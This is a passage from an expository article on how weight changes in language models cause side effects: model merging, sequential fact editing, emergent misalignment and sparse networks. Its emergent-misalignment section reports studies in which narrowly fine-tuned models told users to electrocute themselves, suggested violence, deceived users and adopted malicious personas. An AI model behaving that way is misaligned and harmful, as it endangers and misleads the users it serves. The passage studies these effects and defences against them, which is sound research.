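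Results also depend heavily on which tasks a developer merges. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a few tasks did badly with almost every merging method, while others lost little. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy on one yes-or-no test, WNLI, fell from 84.5% to between 11% and 20%, depending on the method. Guessing would give about 50%, so the merged models hadn't simply lost the skill. They may have been using another task's answer labels, or answering in a format that was scored as wrong. Either problem would come from similar tasks requiring different forms of answer, not from a lack of room in the model.

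Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the effect of relatedness directly. They predicted a merged model's output by adding the changes that two task vectors cause separately, then measured the difference between the real and predicted outputs as a fraction of the total change. On programming prompts, this difference was 2.5% for programming and mathematics, 8.5% for programming and safety, and 9.3% for two vectors trained on the same programming task. Replacing the second task vector with a random vector of the same length reduced it to about 0.4%. A random vector may have little effect on the output even by itself, so this comparison doesn't rule out packing.

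Repeating the experiment at different model sizes gives stronger evidence against packing as the main cause. The discrepancy for programming and safety exceeded the one for programming and mathematics by 6.2 percentage points in a model with 0.5 billion weights, 6.0 points at 1.5 billion and 9.5 points at 7 billion. If a lack of room had caused this difference, it should have shrunk as the models grew. The difference also depended on the prompt. On mathematics prompts, it was at most two points in all three models. On a set of public programming prompts, it fell from 6.9 points to 0.3 when the researchers put the prompts into the format used to train the experts. A test in that format could therefore miss interference that appears when users write their requests differently.

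## Rewriting thousands of facts in a trained model

Merging combines a few large sets of weight changes, but developers can also make thousands of small ones, for example to correct outdated facts. Recalling one fact is a narrow behavior that is easy to test, and the dimensions of the edited matrices limit how many facts a developer can rewrite exactly. This makes fact editing a good test of whether side effects come from limited capacity. Common methods ruin a model after a few hundred or a few thousand edits, but the damage comes from how they combine the edits. A better method avoids the collapse but still causes smaller side effects.

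### A weight matrix as a memory

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block. The block turns the activation vector into a longer vector k, multiplies k by a weight matrix W, and adds the result, v = Wk, to the activations. Researchers treat W as a memory, with k as the key and v as the value.

Suppose a developer wants to change how a model completes "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". Most editing methods take the key at the last token of the subject's name, "Kingdom", in an early layer. The value for that key carries information about the country, which later layers use to produce the answer. The developer searches for a new value that makes the model give the new name, then changes W so that the same key produces this value. If r is the new value minus the old one, the weight change Δ must satisfy Δk = r.

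For a single fact, the smallest such change is Δ = rkᵀ/(k · k), where kᵀ is the key written as a row. This also changes the value for any other key k′ by r(k′ · k)/(k · k), so only keys perpendicular to k keep their values.

### How many facts fit exactly

A developer can freely choose new values for any set of linearly independent keys, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of R are the requested changes to their values, the weight update Δ = R(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ produces every change exactly. Keys in LLaMA3 8B have 14,336 entries, so one matrix can remap at most 14,336 linearly independent keys. Those keys then determine the value for any further key. For example, if the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) get new values, the value for (1, 1) changes by the sum of the two changes.

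As with the earlier rank limit, protecting facts that should stay the same reduces the number of possible edits. If the protected keys span p dimensions, a matrix with 14,336-dimensional keys allows at most 14,336 − p independent edits. Protecting every key that ordinary text produces would leave no dimensions for edits.

However, text uses some directions much more than others. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the keys Wikipedia text produces in LLaMA3 and GPT-J, the top 1% of singular values made up over 23% of the total. These values measure how strongly the keys use each direction. An edit that mainly uses the less-used directions can therefore do little damage.

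### Solving for all the edits together

MEMIT, a widely used editing method from 2023, looks for a compromise between new and old facts. If K₀ contains a large sample of keys from ordinary text, MEMIT minimizes

|ΔK − R|² + λ|ΔK₀|².

The first term is the error on the new facts. The second is the disturbance to everything else, and λ sets how much it counts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RKᵀA⁻¹, where A = KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ.

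AlphaEdit, a later method, protects the sampled keys with null-space projection instead.

Neither method makes the full requested change. With MEMIT, a single edit makes a fraction E/(1 + E) of it, where E = kᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k is large if the key k points in a direction that rarely occurs in ordinary text. The fraction is 90% when E = 9 and 50% when E = 1.

For several edits at once, *MetaKE* (2026) derives a matrix T whose entries give the share of each requested change that reaches each edited fact. T is the control matrix for these facts. Suppose two keys have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6, and λK₀K₀ᵀ is 0.1 times the identity matrix. If a developer computes the two edits separately and adds them up, each fact receives 91% of its own change and 55% of the other fact's. If the developer solves for both together, each fact receives 87% of its own change and 7% of the other's. The keys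 overlap just as much in both cases, so most of the interference came from computing the edits separately.

### Adding one fact at a time

Facts change at different times, so developers often have to edit a model in sequence. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues found that two standard methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed by about 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3, but joint editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

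The rule that reproduces the joint solution follows from the formula for Δ. After j edits, the joint solution satisfies

ΔⱼAⱼ = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rⱼkⱼᵀ.

A new fact with key k and requested change r adds kkᵀ to A and rkᵀ to the right-hand side:

Δⱼ₊₁Aⱼ₊₁ = ΔⱼAⱼ + rkᵀ = Δⱼ(Aⱼ₊₁ − kkᵀ) + rkᵀ.

Multiplying by the inverse of Aⱼ₊₁ gives

Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + (r − Δⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹.

The matrix Aⱼ₊₁ includes every earlier key, which limits how much a new edit disturbs earlier ones. The term −Δⱼk subtracts the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for the new key. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, repeating MEMIT for each fact leaves out both the earlier keys and this correction. AlphaEdit's sequential rule includes the earlier keys but not the correction.

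The new rule doesn't need to store the edited facts, because A stays the same size however many facts are edited. But rounding errors can build up. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, a fast version that updates the inverse of A step by step had a success rate of 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for the joint solution. A version that recomputes Δ from stored sums matched the joint solution. Matching it exactly also requires editing each layer independently, which MEMIT's usual procedure does not do.

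### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues link the collapse to growth in the edited weights. They measure the size of W as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that no requested change is longer than Cᵣ, no key is longer than Cₖ, and the average squared component of the keys along any direction is at least α. With λ = 1, they prove these limits on how much the size can increase after t edits:

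| Rule | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| Repeating MEMIT | Cᵣt / (2√m) |
| Including earlier keys | (CᵣCₖ/α)(1 + ln t) |
| Reproducing the joint solution | CᵣCₖ/α |

Here m is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ. When a developer repeats MEMIT, the limit on what each edit can add stays the same, so the total can grow linearly. When A includes the earlier keys, A grows in proportion to the number of edits, so edit s can add at most an amount proportional to 1/s. Because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + ln t, the total then grows at most logarithmically. In the joint solution, the bounds on RKᵀ and A both grow in proportion to t, so their ratio stays constant.

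A model with one weight shows the difference. Let every key be 1, let K₀K₀ᵀ be 1, and let every edit request the same change of 1 from the original value. The weight then changes by the following amounts:

| Edits | Repeating MEMIT | Including earlier keys | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

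Only the joint solution approaches the intended change of 1. The example is a worst case, because an editor that checked the current value first would not repeat a change it had already made.

Real models show a similar contrast. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied MEMIT to GPT-J in rounds of 100 edits. The size of one matrix rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and 20,947 after 10,000. With the rule that reproduces the joint solution, the size of the layer of Qwen3-8B that grew the most rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000. But the bounds can't predict when a model will fail. Keys and requested changes can become longer as a model deteriorates, which speeds up the growth.

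### Why the collapse was not a capacity limit

Liu and colleagues report detailed results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, a test set in which each edit replaces a true answer with a false one. They used MEMIT's objective and the new rule. An edit succeeds when the new answer is the model's most probable answer to the edited prompt.

| Edits | Success | Success on paraphrases | Locality | MMLU (knowledge) |
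|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The model lost only two percentage points on MMLU, and more than nine in ten edits still worked. LLaMA3, which had collapsed by about 2,000 sequential edits, had a success rate of 92.5% after 10,000 with the new rule. Its matrices could therefore hold at least five times as many edits as it had received when it collapsed. About half of the edits to Qwen failed when the researchers rephrased the prompt, so many changed the response to one wording rather than the fact in general.

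Success falls slowly as edits accumulate, possibly because the matrices are filling up. The next table compares success with the number of dimensions in each model's keys.

| Model | Key dimension | 10,000 edits as a share of it | Success after 6,000 | Success after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 6,400 | 156% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12,288 | 81% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 14,336 | 70% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
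| GPT-J | 16,384 | 61% | 98.0% | 95.6% |

After 10,000 edits, the models with larger keys did better, as we would expect if the models were running out of room for edits. But the models ranked differently after 6,000 edits, and they differ in many other ways. The final column also mixes two methods, using MEMIT's objective for Qwen and AlphaEdit's for the rest.

GPT2-XL received more edits than its keys have dimensions, so no single matrix could have produced all the new values exactly. Nine in ten edits still worked, probably because the researchers edited five layers and because an edit succeeds whenever the new answer is more probable than any other, even if the value is inexact.

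### Whether the other facts stayed the same

Locality measures whether a model still correctly answers questions that the edits were not about. In CounterFact, these questions are about other subjects that had the same answer as the edited subject before the edit. For example, if an edit changes where one person works, a locality question might ask where a colleague works.

Qwen3-8B's locality of 8.8% is low mostly because of how the test scores answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that LLaMA3 scores 21.3% and Qwen2.5-7B 14.8% before any editing. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so "MIT" is marked wrong if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The low score alone is therefore weak evidence of side effects. The fall from 11.3% to 8.8% as the number of edits grew is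 better evidence, because the test stayed the same.

A more direct test compares each edited model with its unedited version. After 2,000 edits that MEMIT computed jointly, the most probable next token was unchanged on 76.8% of the locality questions for LLaMA3 and 61.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, although LLaMA3's exact-match score had risen slightly, to 23.4%. A changed token can begin an equally good answer, but changes this frequent show that even joint edits affect many outputs they were not meant to change.

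Raising λ a hundredfold increased LLaMA3's share of unchanged tokens to 95.4%, but a higher λ also reduces how much of each requested change an edit achieves. One would expect this trade-off if new and old facts share the same directions. However, the locality questions are closely related to the edited facts, so part of the effect could come from overlap between the facts themselves.

AlphaEdit is meant to leave other facts alone, but it did worse than MEMIT on this test, with LLaMA3's top token unchanged on only 71.2% of the questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which only approximately avoids the keys of other facts. The two methods had looked about equally precise on the older scores.

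### Facts with nearly the same key

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, argue that superposition is the fundamental reason why sequential editing fails. They calculate how much an edit to fact i changes the value for fact j, as a fraction of the intended change:

p = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ.

In every model examined, most of these fractions were close to zero but not zero. The fractions were generally smaller in larger models, which is consistent with overlap caused by packing.

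Some large overlaps didn't shrink. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the keys for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was above 0.95. If a developer edits that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language, the model also makes it Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such facts are related, since both men were native Russian speakers. But "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had nearly identical keys. The names in each pair end in the same characters, and the first layer has combined little of the preceding text, so the shared endings are a likely cause. If so, editing a later layer could help more than making the first one wider.

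Joint editing succeeds even though the keys overlap just as much when a developer solves for all the edits together. This is strong evidence that superposition is not the fundamental cause of the collapse. Hu and colleagues' analysis uses an editing rule that does not protect earlier edits. Overlap explains how an edit can disturb another fact, but the editing rule determines how far those disturbances accumulate.

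### Which directions the edits damage

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse through the structure of the weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple maps, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a strength called its singular value. In LLaMA3, keeping only the strongest maps, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on language tests. Random changes to the strongest directions also did much more harm than equally large changes to the weakest.

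The researchers then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. LLaMA3's general abilities were stable for about ten rounds and had almost disappeared by the twentieth. By then, leading directions of the edited matrix had become nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

To test this explanation, they removed the part of every update that involved the strongest directions. Versions of LLaMA3 edited with this protection kept an average of 86% of their performance on the language tests after 10,000 edits, whereas ordinary MEMIT had reduced it to almost zero after 3,000. MEMIT's edits also worked better with fewer directions available, so a lack of directions can't have caused the collapse.

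The protection also kept the weights much smaller. In GPT-J, the matrix that had grown to 20,947 without it reached only 163. The protection could therefore help partly by keeping the changes small, although the comparison of equally large random changes shows that direction matters too.

Protecting the strongest directions only partly prevented the edits from affecting answers about related subjects. Another CounterFact score measures how often the model still prefers the old answer to the new one on questions about those subjects. LLaMA3 scored 89.7% before editing, 48.1% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and 62.2% with the protection.

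### Damage that edit scores miss

A model can pass the usual editing tests after losing most of its general abilities. Anand (2026), in *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method, using published settings. Three of the edited models scored near chance (25%) on MMLU. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B from 62.75% to 27.5%, while Mistral 7B scored 24.25% after MEMIT and 21.25% after an aggressive form of fine-tuning. Edit success was 100% throughout, and locality looked normal.

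Making the same 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit damaged Qwen by very different amounts, depending on the order and batch size. Qwen's MMLU scores after editing were 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75% for three different orders, 22.75% for batches of 50, and 57.5% for batches of 200. The number of facts and the size of the network did not change, so these differences must come from the procedure.

Editing can have side effects that don't change a model's MMLU score. Anand gave edited models passages that contradicted their own answers about unedited facts, and measured how strongly each model preferred the passage's answer. Some passages were correct updates and others were false. After 1,000 edits with a gentler form of fine-tuning, Qwen's MMLU score was unchanged, but its preferences varied 36% less from fact to fact, and it had become worse at distinguishing when to rely on a passage. When the models had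 to answer questions from conflicting documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with the gentler fine-tuning and to 45.4% with MEMIT.

A random weight change of the same size had almost no effect on the preferences, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain this damage. MEMIT had changed five layers, and the change to any single layer had almost no effect by itself. Added together, the five separate effects would have made the preferences only about 3% less varied, but the full edit made them 38% less varied. A developer who measured side effects one layer at a time and added them up would have missed nearly all of this damage.

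## Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Fact edits mostly disturb other facts and the general abilities a model needs to use them. Training on one narrow fault can also change behaviors that seem unrelated to it. For example, a chatbot trained to write insecure code may start recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of developers and users. It may happen because feature directions lie close together, or because many behaviors share a general trait. The evidence so far fits a shared trait better. A model can learn the narrow fault alone, but ordinary training rarely produces that result.

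### The insecure code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the model's answers, which included telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly.

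Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored low on alignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the result depends heavily on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

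The most informative control used nearly the same insecure code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't explain the effect by itself, and it seems to matter what the code implied about its author.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in each area made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much, so the effect can't simply come from fine-tuning wearing away safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also had this effect, even though a reward carries far less information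 than a written example.

Domingues and colleagues have since run the widest comparison, with eight open models and 13 training sets. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, and for 12 of the sets they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in how they misbehaved, for example in how often they deceived users or produced abusive text.

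*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports, however, that the effect is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast with the security course in Qwen2.5-14B. On the eight selected questions, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The evidence that training on bad advice causes broader misalignment is therefore stronger than the evidence that changing the stated purpose of the training data prevents it.

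### The superposition account

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) give a geometric explanation in their ACL paper *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Features in superposition overlap, so fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens others with similar directions. If some of those features are harmful, the model becomes more harmful in general.

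The argument needs only one gradient step. Suppose a layer turns an input x into activations Wx, and training needs to strengthen a feature with direction u. The strength of that feature is u · Wx, and its gradient with respect to W is uxᵀ. A step of size η therefore changes the weights by

ΔW = ηuxᵀ.

On a different input x′, the strength of a harmful feature with direction v then changes by

v · ΔWx′ = η(v · u)(x · x′).

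The side effect is the product of the overlap between the features and the overlap between the inputs. If all four vectors have length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between the features and 0.5 between the inputs, then the harmful feature gains 15% as much on the new input as the intended feature gains on the training input.

Minegishi and colleagues tested the account on Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features tied to the training data and those tied to harmful behavior. These two groups of features were closer together for data that causes emergent misalignment than for data that doesn't. The same pattern held for bad advice about health, careers and legal matters.

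Removing the training samples closest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing random samples did. Distance in activation space therefore helps identify the harmful samples, although about two thirds of the misalignment remained.

There is also some evidence that overlap between inputs plays a role. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for test prompts. The more the two sets of activations overlapped, the more similar the shifts were. The researchers could also use the activations for a test question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the model's answer would be afterwards.

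These results show that nearby features change together, but not why they are near each other. Accidental packing seems unlikely to be the whole reason. Accidental overlaps in a wide layer are small and as likely to be negative as positive, so strengthening one harmful feature would weaken about as many others as it strengthened. For training to make a model consistently more harmful, most harmful features have to overlap positively with the one being strengthened, and a shared meaning would produce that overlap.

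### The persona account

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas, which are characters with consistent traits that a model can imitate. The text a model first learns from contains many characters, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice reinforces anything that makes bad advice more likely, including imitating a malicious character, and such a character also gives bad answers on other subjects.

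To look for such personas, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They selected the 1,000 features that had become most active after fine-tuning on incorrect data, and steered the model with each. Ten had a strong effect in both directions. Adding one to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the misalignment.

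The most effective feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The increase in its activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona when it was rewarded for insecure code.

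A single persona can't explain all of these results. Steering with the toxic feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase errors. Domingues and colleagues likewise found different profiles among models with the same overall rate. The account fits these findings better if it includes several related traits, which each training set strengthens to a different degree.

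Later tests with open models support it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models and found that steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web pages for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes the weights in similar directions, and that models with weights halfway between two such fine-tunes are still coherent and broadly misaligned.

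Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the difference in activations. Because the text was identical, the difference reflects only the change of speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets in a layer of that width.

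Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, which had received no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, these measurements all come from one model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault.

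### Learning only the narrow behavior

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a narrow fault can be adjusted independently of broad misalignment. They trained models to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere.

To do this, they added a penalty to the usual training objective. Besides learning the bad medical answers, the model had to keep its output probabilities on other subjects close to those of the original model. The total loss is

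loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With a large enough penalty, the model learned the narrow fault without the broad one. This is much like the penalty that prevented forgetting when Marek and colleagues taught a model a new programming language.

They then investigated why training needs the penalty to reach the narrow solution. The broad solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back toward general misalignment.

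A model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Let p be the strength of a shared trait and q the strength of a fault that affects only medical advice. Suppose the amount of bad medical advice is 3p + q, and the amount of harm on other subjects is p. Both numbers start at zero, and the training target is one unit of bad medical advice.

| | p | q | Bad medical advice | Harm elsewhere | Length of change |
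|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Narrow solution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient training changes each number in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it mostly raises p. The narrow solution fits the data equally well but needs a change about three times as long. If the developer adds a penalty on p, only the narrow solution has a total loss of zero.

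In this example the two behaviors have independent read vectors, so the rank limit allows a developer to adjust them separately. But the angle between those vectors is only 18 degrees, so adjusting the behaviors separately takes a much larger change than adjusting them together. Emergent misalignment seems to be a case of this kind. Soligo and colleagues' narrow models show that the same network can have one behavior without the other, although training strongly tends to produce both.

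Some methods overcome that preference more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests a KL divergence penalty and three other interventions as protection for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. According to Domingues and colleagues, such defenses reduce the problem but don't fully remove it. One difficulty is that a penalty protects only the kinds of prompts that the developer includes in it.

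Blocking the shared directions during training can also limit the broad change in behavior. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. This cut emergent misalignment tenfold while preserving the model's performance on its training task. Nadaf's similar intervention destroyed the narrow behavior, perhaps because giving reckless medical advice is part of being a reckless character, while writing insecure code may depend less on that character.

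Small differences between such methods can reverse the result. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning instead of removing that direction. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the steering.

### What would separate the two accounts

Much of the evidence fits both the superposition and persona accounts. If malice is a trait that many behaviors share, features related to malice should have similar directions. Wang and colleagues' ten features overlap with one another more than random features would. Finding that harmful features lie close to the training features therefore supports both accounts.

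The filtering result is ambiguous for the same reason. Minegishi and colleagues also had a language model pick out harmful samples by reading them, and removing those worked about as well as removing the samples nearest to the harmful features. Distance may therefore measure what the samples mean. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them directly.

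The clearest test would be to train several models on the same text, with the same depth but different widths, and then fine-tune each on the same bad advice until all had learned it equally well. Overlap that shrank as width increased would come from packing, while overlap that stayed the same would be intrinsic. Young proposes a similar test for safety and capabilities.

The largest of the three Gemma models has layers twice as wide as the smallest, but the models also differ in depth, and Google trained them on very different amounts of text. An experiment with artificial data would isolate the effect of width better. The researchers would know every feature, as in Wasilewski and colleagues' study of forgetting, so they could make some behaviors depend on a common trait and leave others unrelated. If training on one behavior changed the unrelated ones only in narrow networks, packing would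 be the cause.

Researchers could also run a test at a single width by choosing pairs of features with the same cosine similarity, some related in meaning and some not, and fine-tuning to strengthen one feature in each pair. If only the angle matters, the other feature should strengthen equally in related and unrelated pairs, but if a shared trait contributes, it should strengthen more in the related pairs.

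Some existing results count against packing as the main cause, since packing implies that larger models should be less affected. Wang and colleagues cite work that found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and GPT-4o shows it too. On the same eight questions, training on insecure code had much less effect on Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model than on GPT-4o, which is probably larger. However, these experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

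In another experiment, Nadaf removed the persona directions from every gradient update to the matrices being trained, so that no update could write directly along them. In the one-layer formula, this sets the overlap v · u to zero, which should eliminate the side effect. But broad misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. The fine-tuning must have activated the persona indirectly, by changing activations that later layers turn into it. Broad misalignment in this model therefore did not require direct overlap between the written direction and the harmful one. The superposition account could still be right if the overlap is spread over several layers.

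Nadaf calculated how much the first gradient step of training would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it slightly more than the same code framed as teaching material, as the persona account predicts, but ordinary harmless chat raised it more than either. So even real overlap between gradients at the start of training can be a poor predictor of which data will make a model harmful.

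The best evidence for a shared trait that doesn't rely on geometry comes from experiments that change the purpose of the training answers. Besides the security course, Nadaf tested a prompt that made the bad behavior unsurprising, so it revealed less about the speaker's character. The prompt weakened the push toward misalignment in the first training step, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of that effect. Nadaf didn't check whether the finished model was any less misaligned.

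### Moving many behaviors together on purpose

Coupling between behaviors can spread improvements as well as faults. Wang and colleagues trained the version of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on 120 examples of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

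Retraining reduced all the misaligned behaviors on a wider range of tests, but some stayed above their original level. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject seem to have suppressed the general misalignment more than the original fault. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage*, a handful of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery was an artifact of differences in answer length.

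Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes the hope that training a model to behave well in one narrow area could make it behave better in general, a kind of "emergent alignment." A developer who relied on this would train a few general values and let them shape thousands of behaviors, including many that nobody had thought to list.

OpenAI's latest guidance for its models relies more on general values than before. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Models should do what people really intend, cause as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their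 instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

A developer who wants a model to tell users when it is unsure could write separate rules for medical questions, legal questions, computer code and every other subject, or could train honesty about uncertainty as a value and expect it to apply everywhere. The second approach works only if the behaviors share a cause inside the model, so the intrinsic overlap that makes separate adjustments difficult is an advantage here.

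The revision relies only partly on coupling, since the Spec still contains firm safety boundaries and rules for deciding whose instructions take priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. OpenAI doesn't justify the change in terms of features or directions, and a document alone can't show that training on five values will change the intended behaviors. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. The company is exploring training methods to help them internalize its principles.

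Relying on a few values also reduces fine control over behavior. If a developer could adjust only the strength of five values, and each had a fixed effect on every behavior, the control matrix would have five columns and a rank of at most five, even if thousands of behaviors responded. The developer could make a model more caring, but if that also made it flatter users, correcting the flattery would require a further adjustment aimed at that behavior. If a model learns one value incorrectly, the error can also affect everything that depends on that value.

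## Networks built to keep behaviors apart

If behaviors disturb each other because they share weights and directions, a network where they share less should have fewer side effects. Researchers have built such networks by holding most weights at zero, sending inputs to separate parts of a layer, or reserving some weights for chosen training data. Other designs store changes outside the network. Most of these designs reduce interference, but they usually lower accuracy or require more computing power. When behaviors share nothing, training one also can't improve another.

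### Networks in which most weights are zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the activation vector. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections from small OpenAI models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

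A neuron with few connections can take part in only a few behaviors. To measure the effect, the researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could still do the task when everything else was held at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

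The separation was still incomplete. The circuit for quotation marks uses nine of its main components' 41 connections, so changing those components could cause side effects through the other 32. The main components of a circuit for counting brackets have 283 connections. Circuit size is therefore an indirect measure of side effects, and a direct test would edit one circuit and then check the other 19 tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights each have an identifiable function, far more than in dense models, which should at least help a developer find what to edit.

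When Gao and colleagues made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. We would expect this if behaviors had been sharing neurons because there were too few. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

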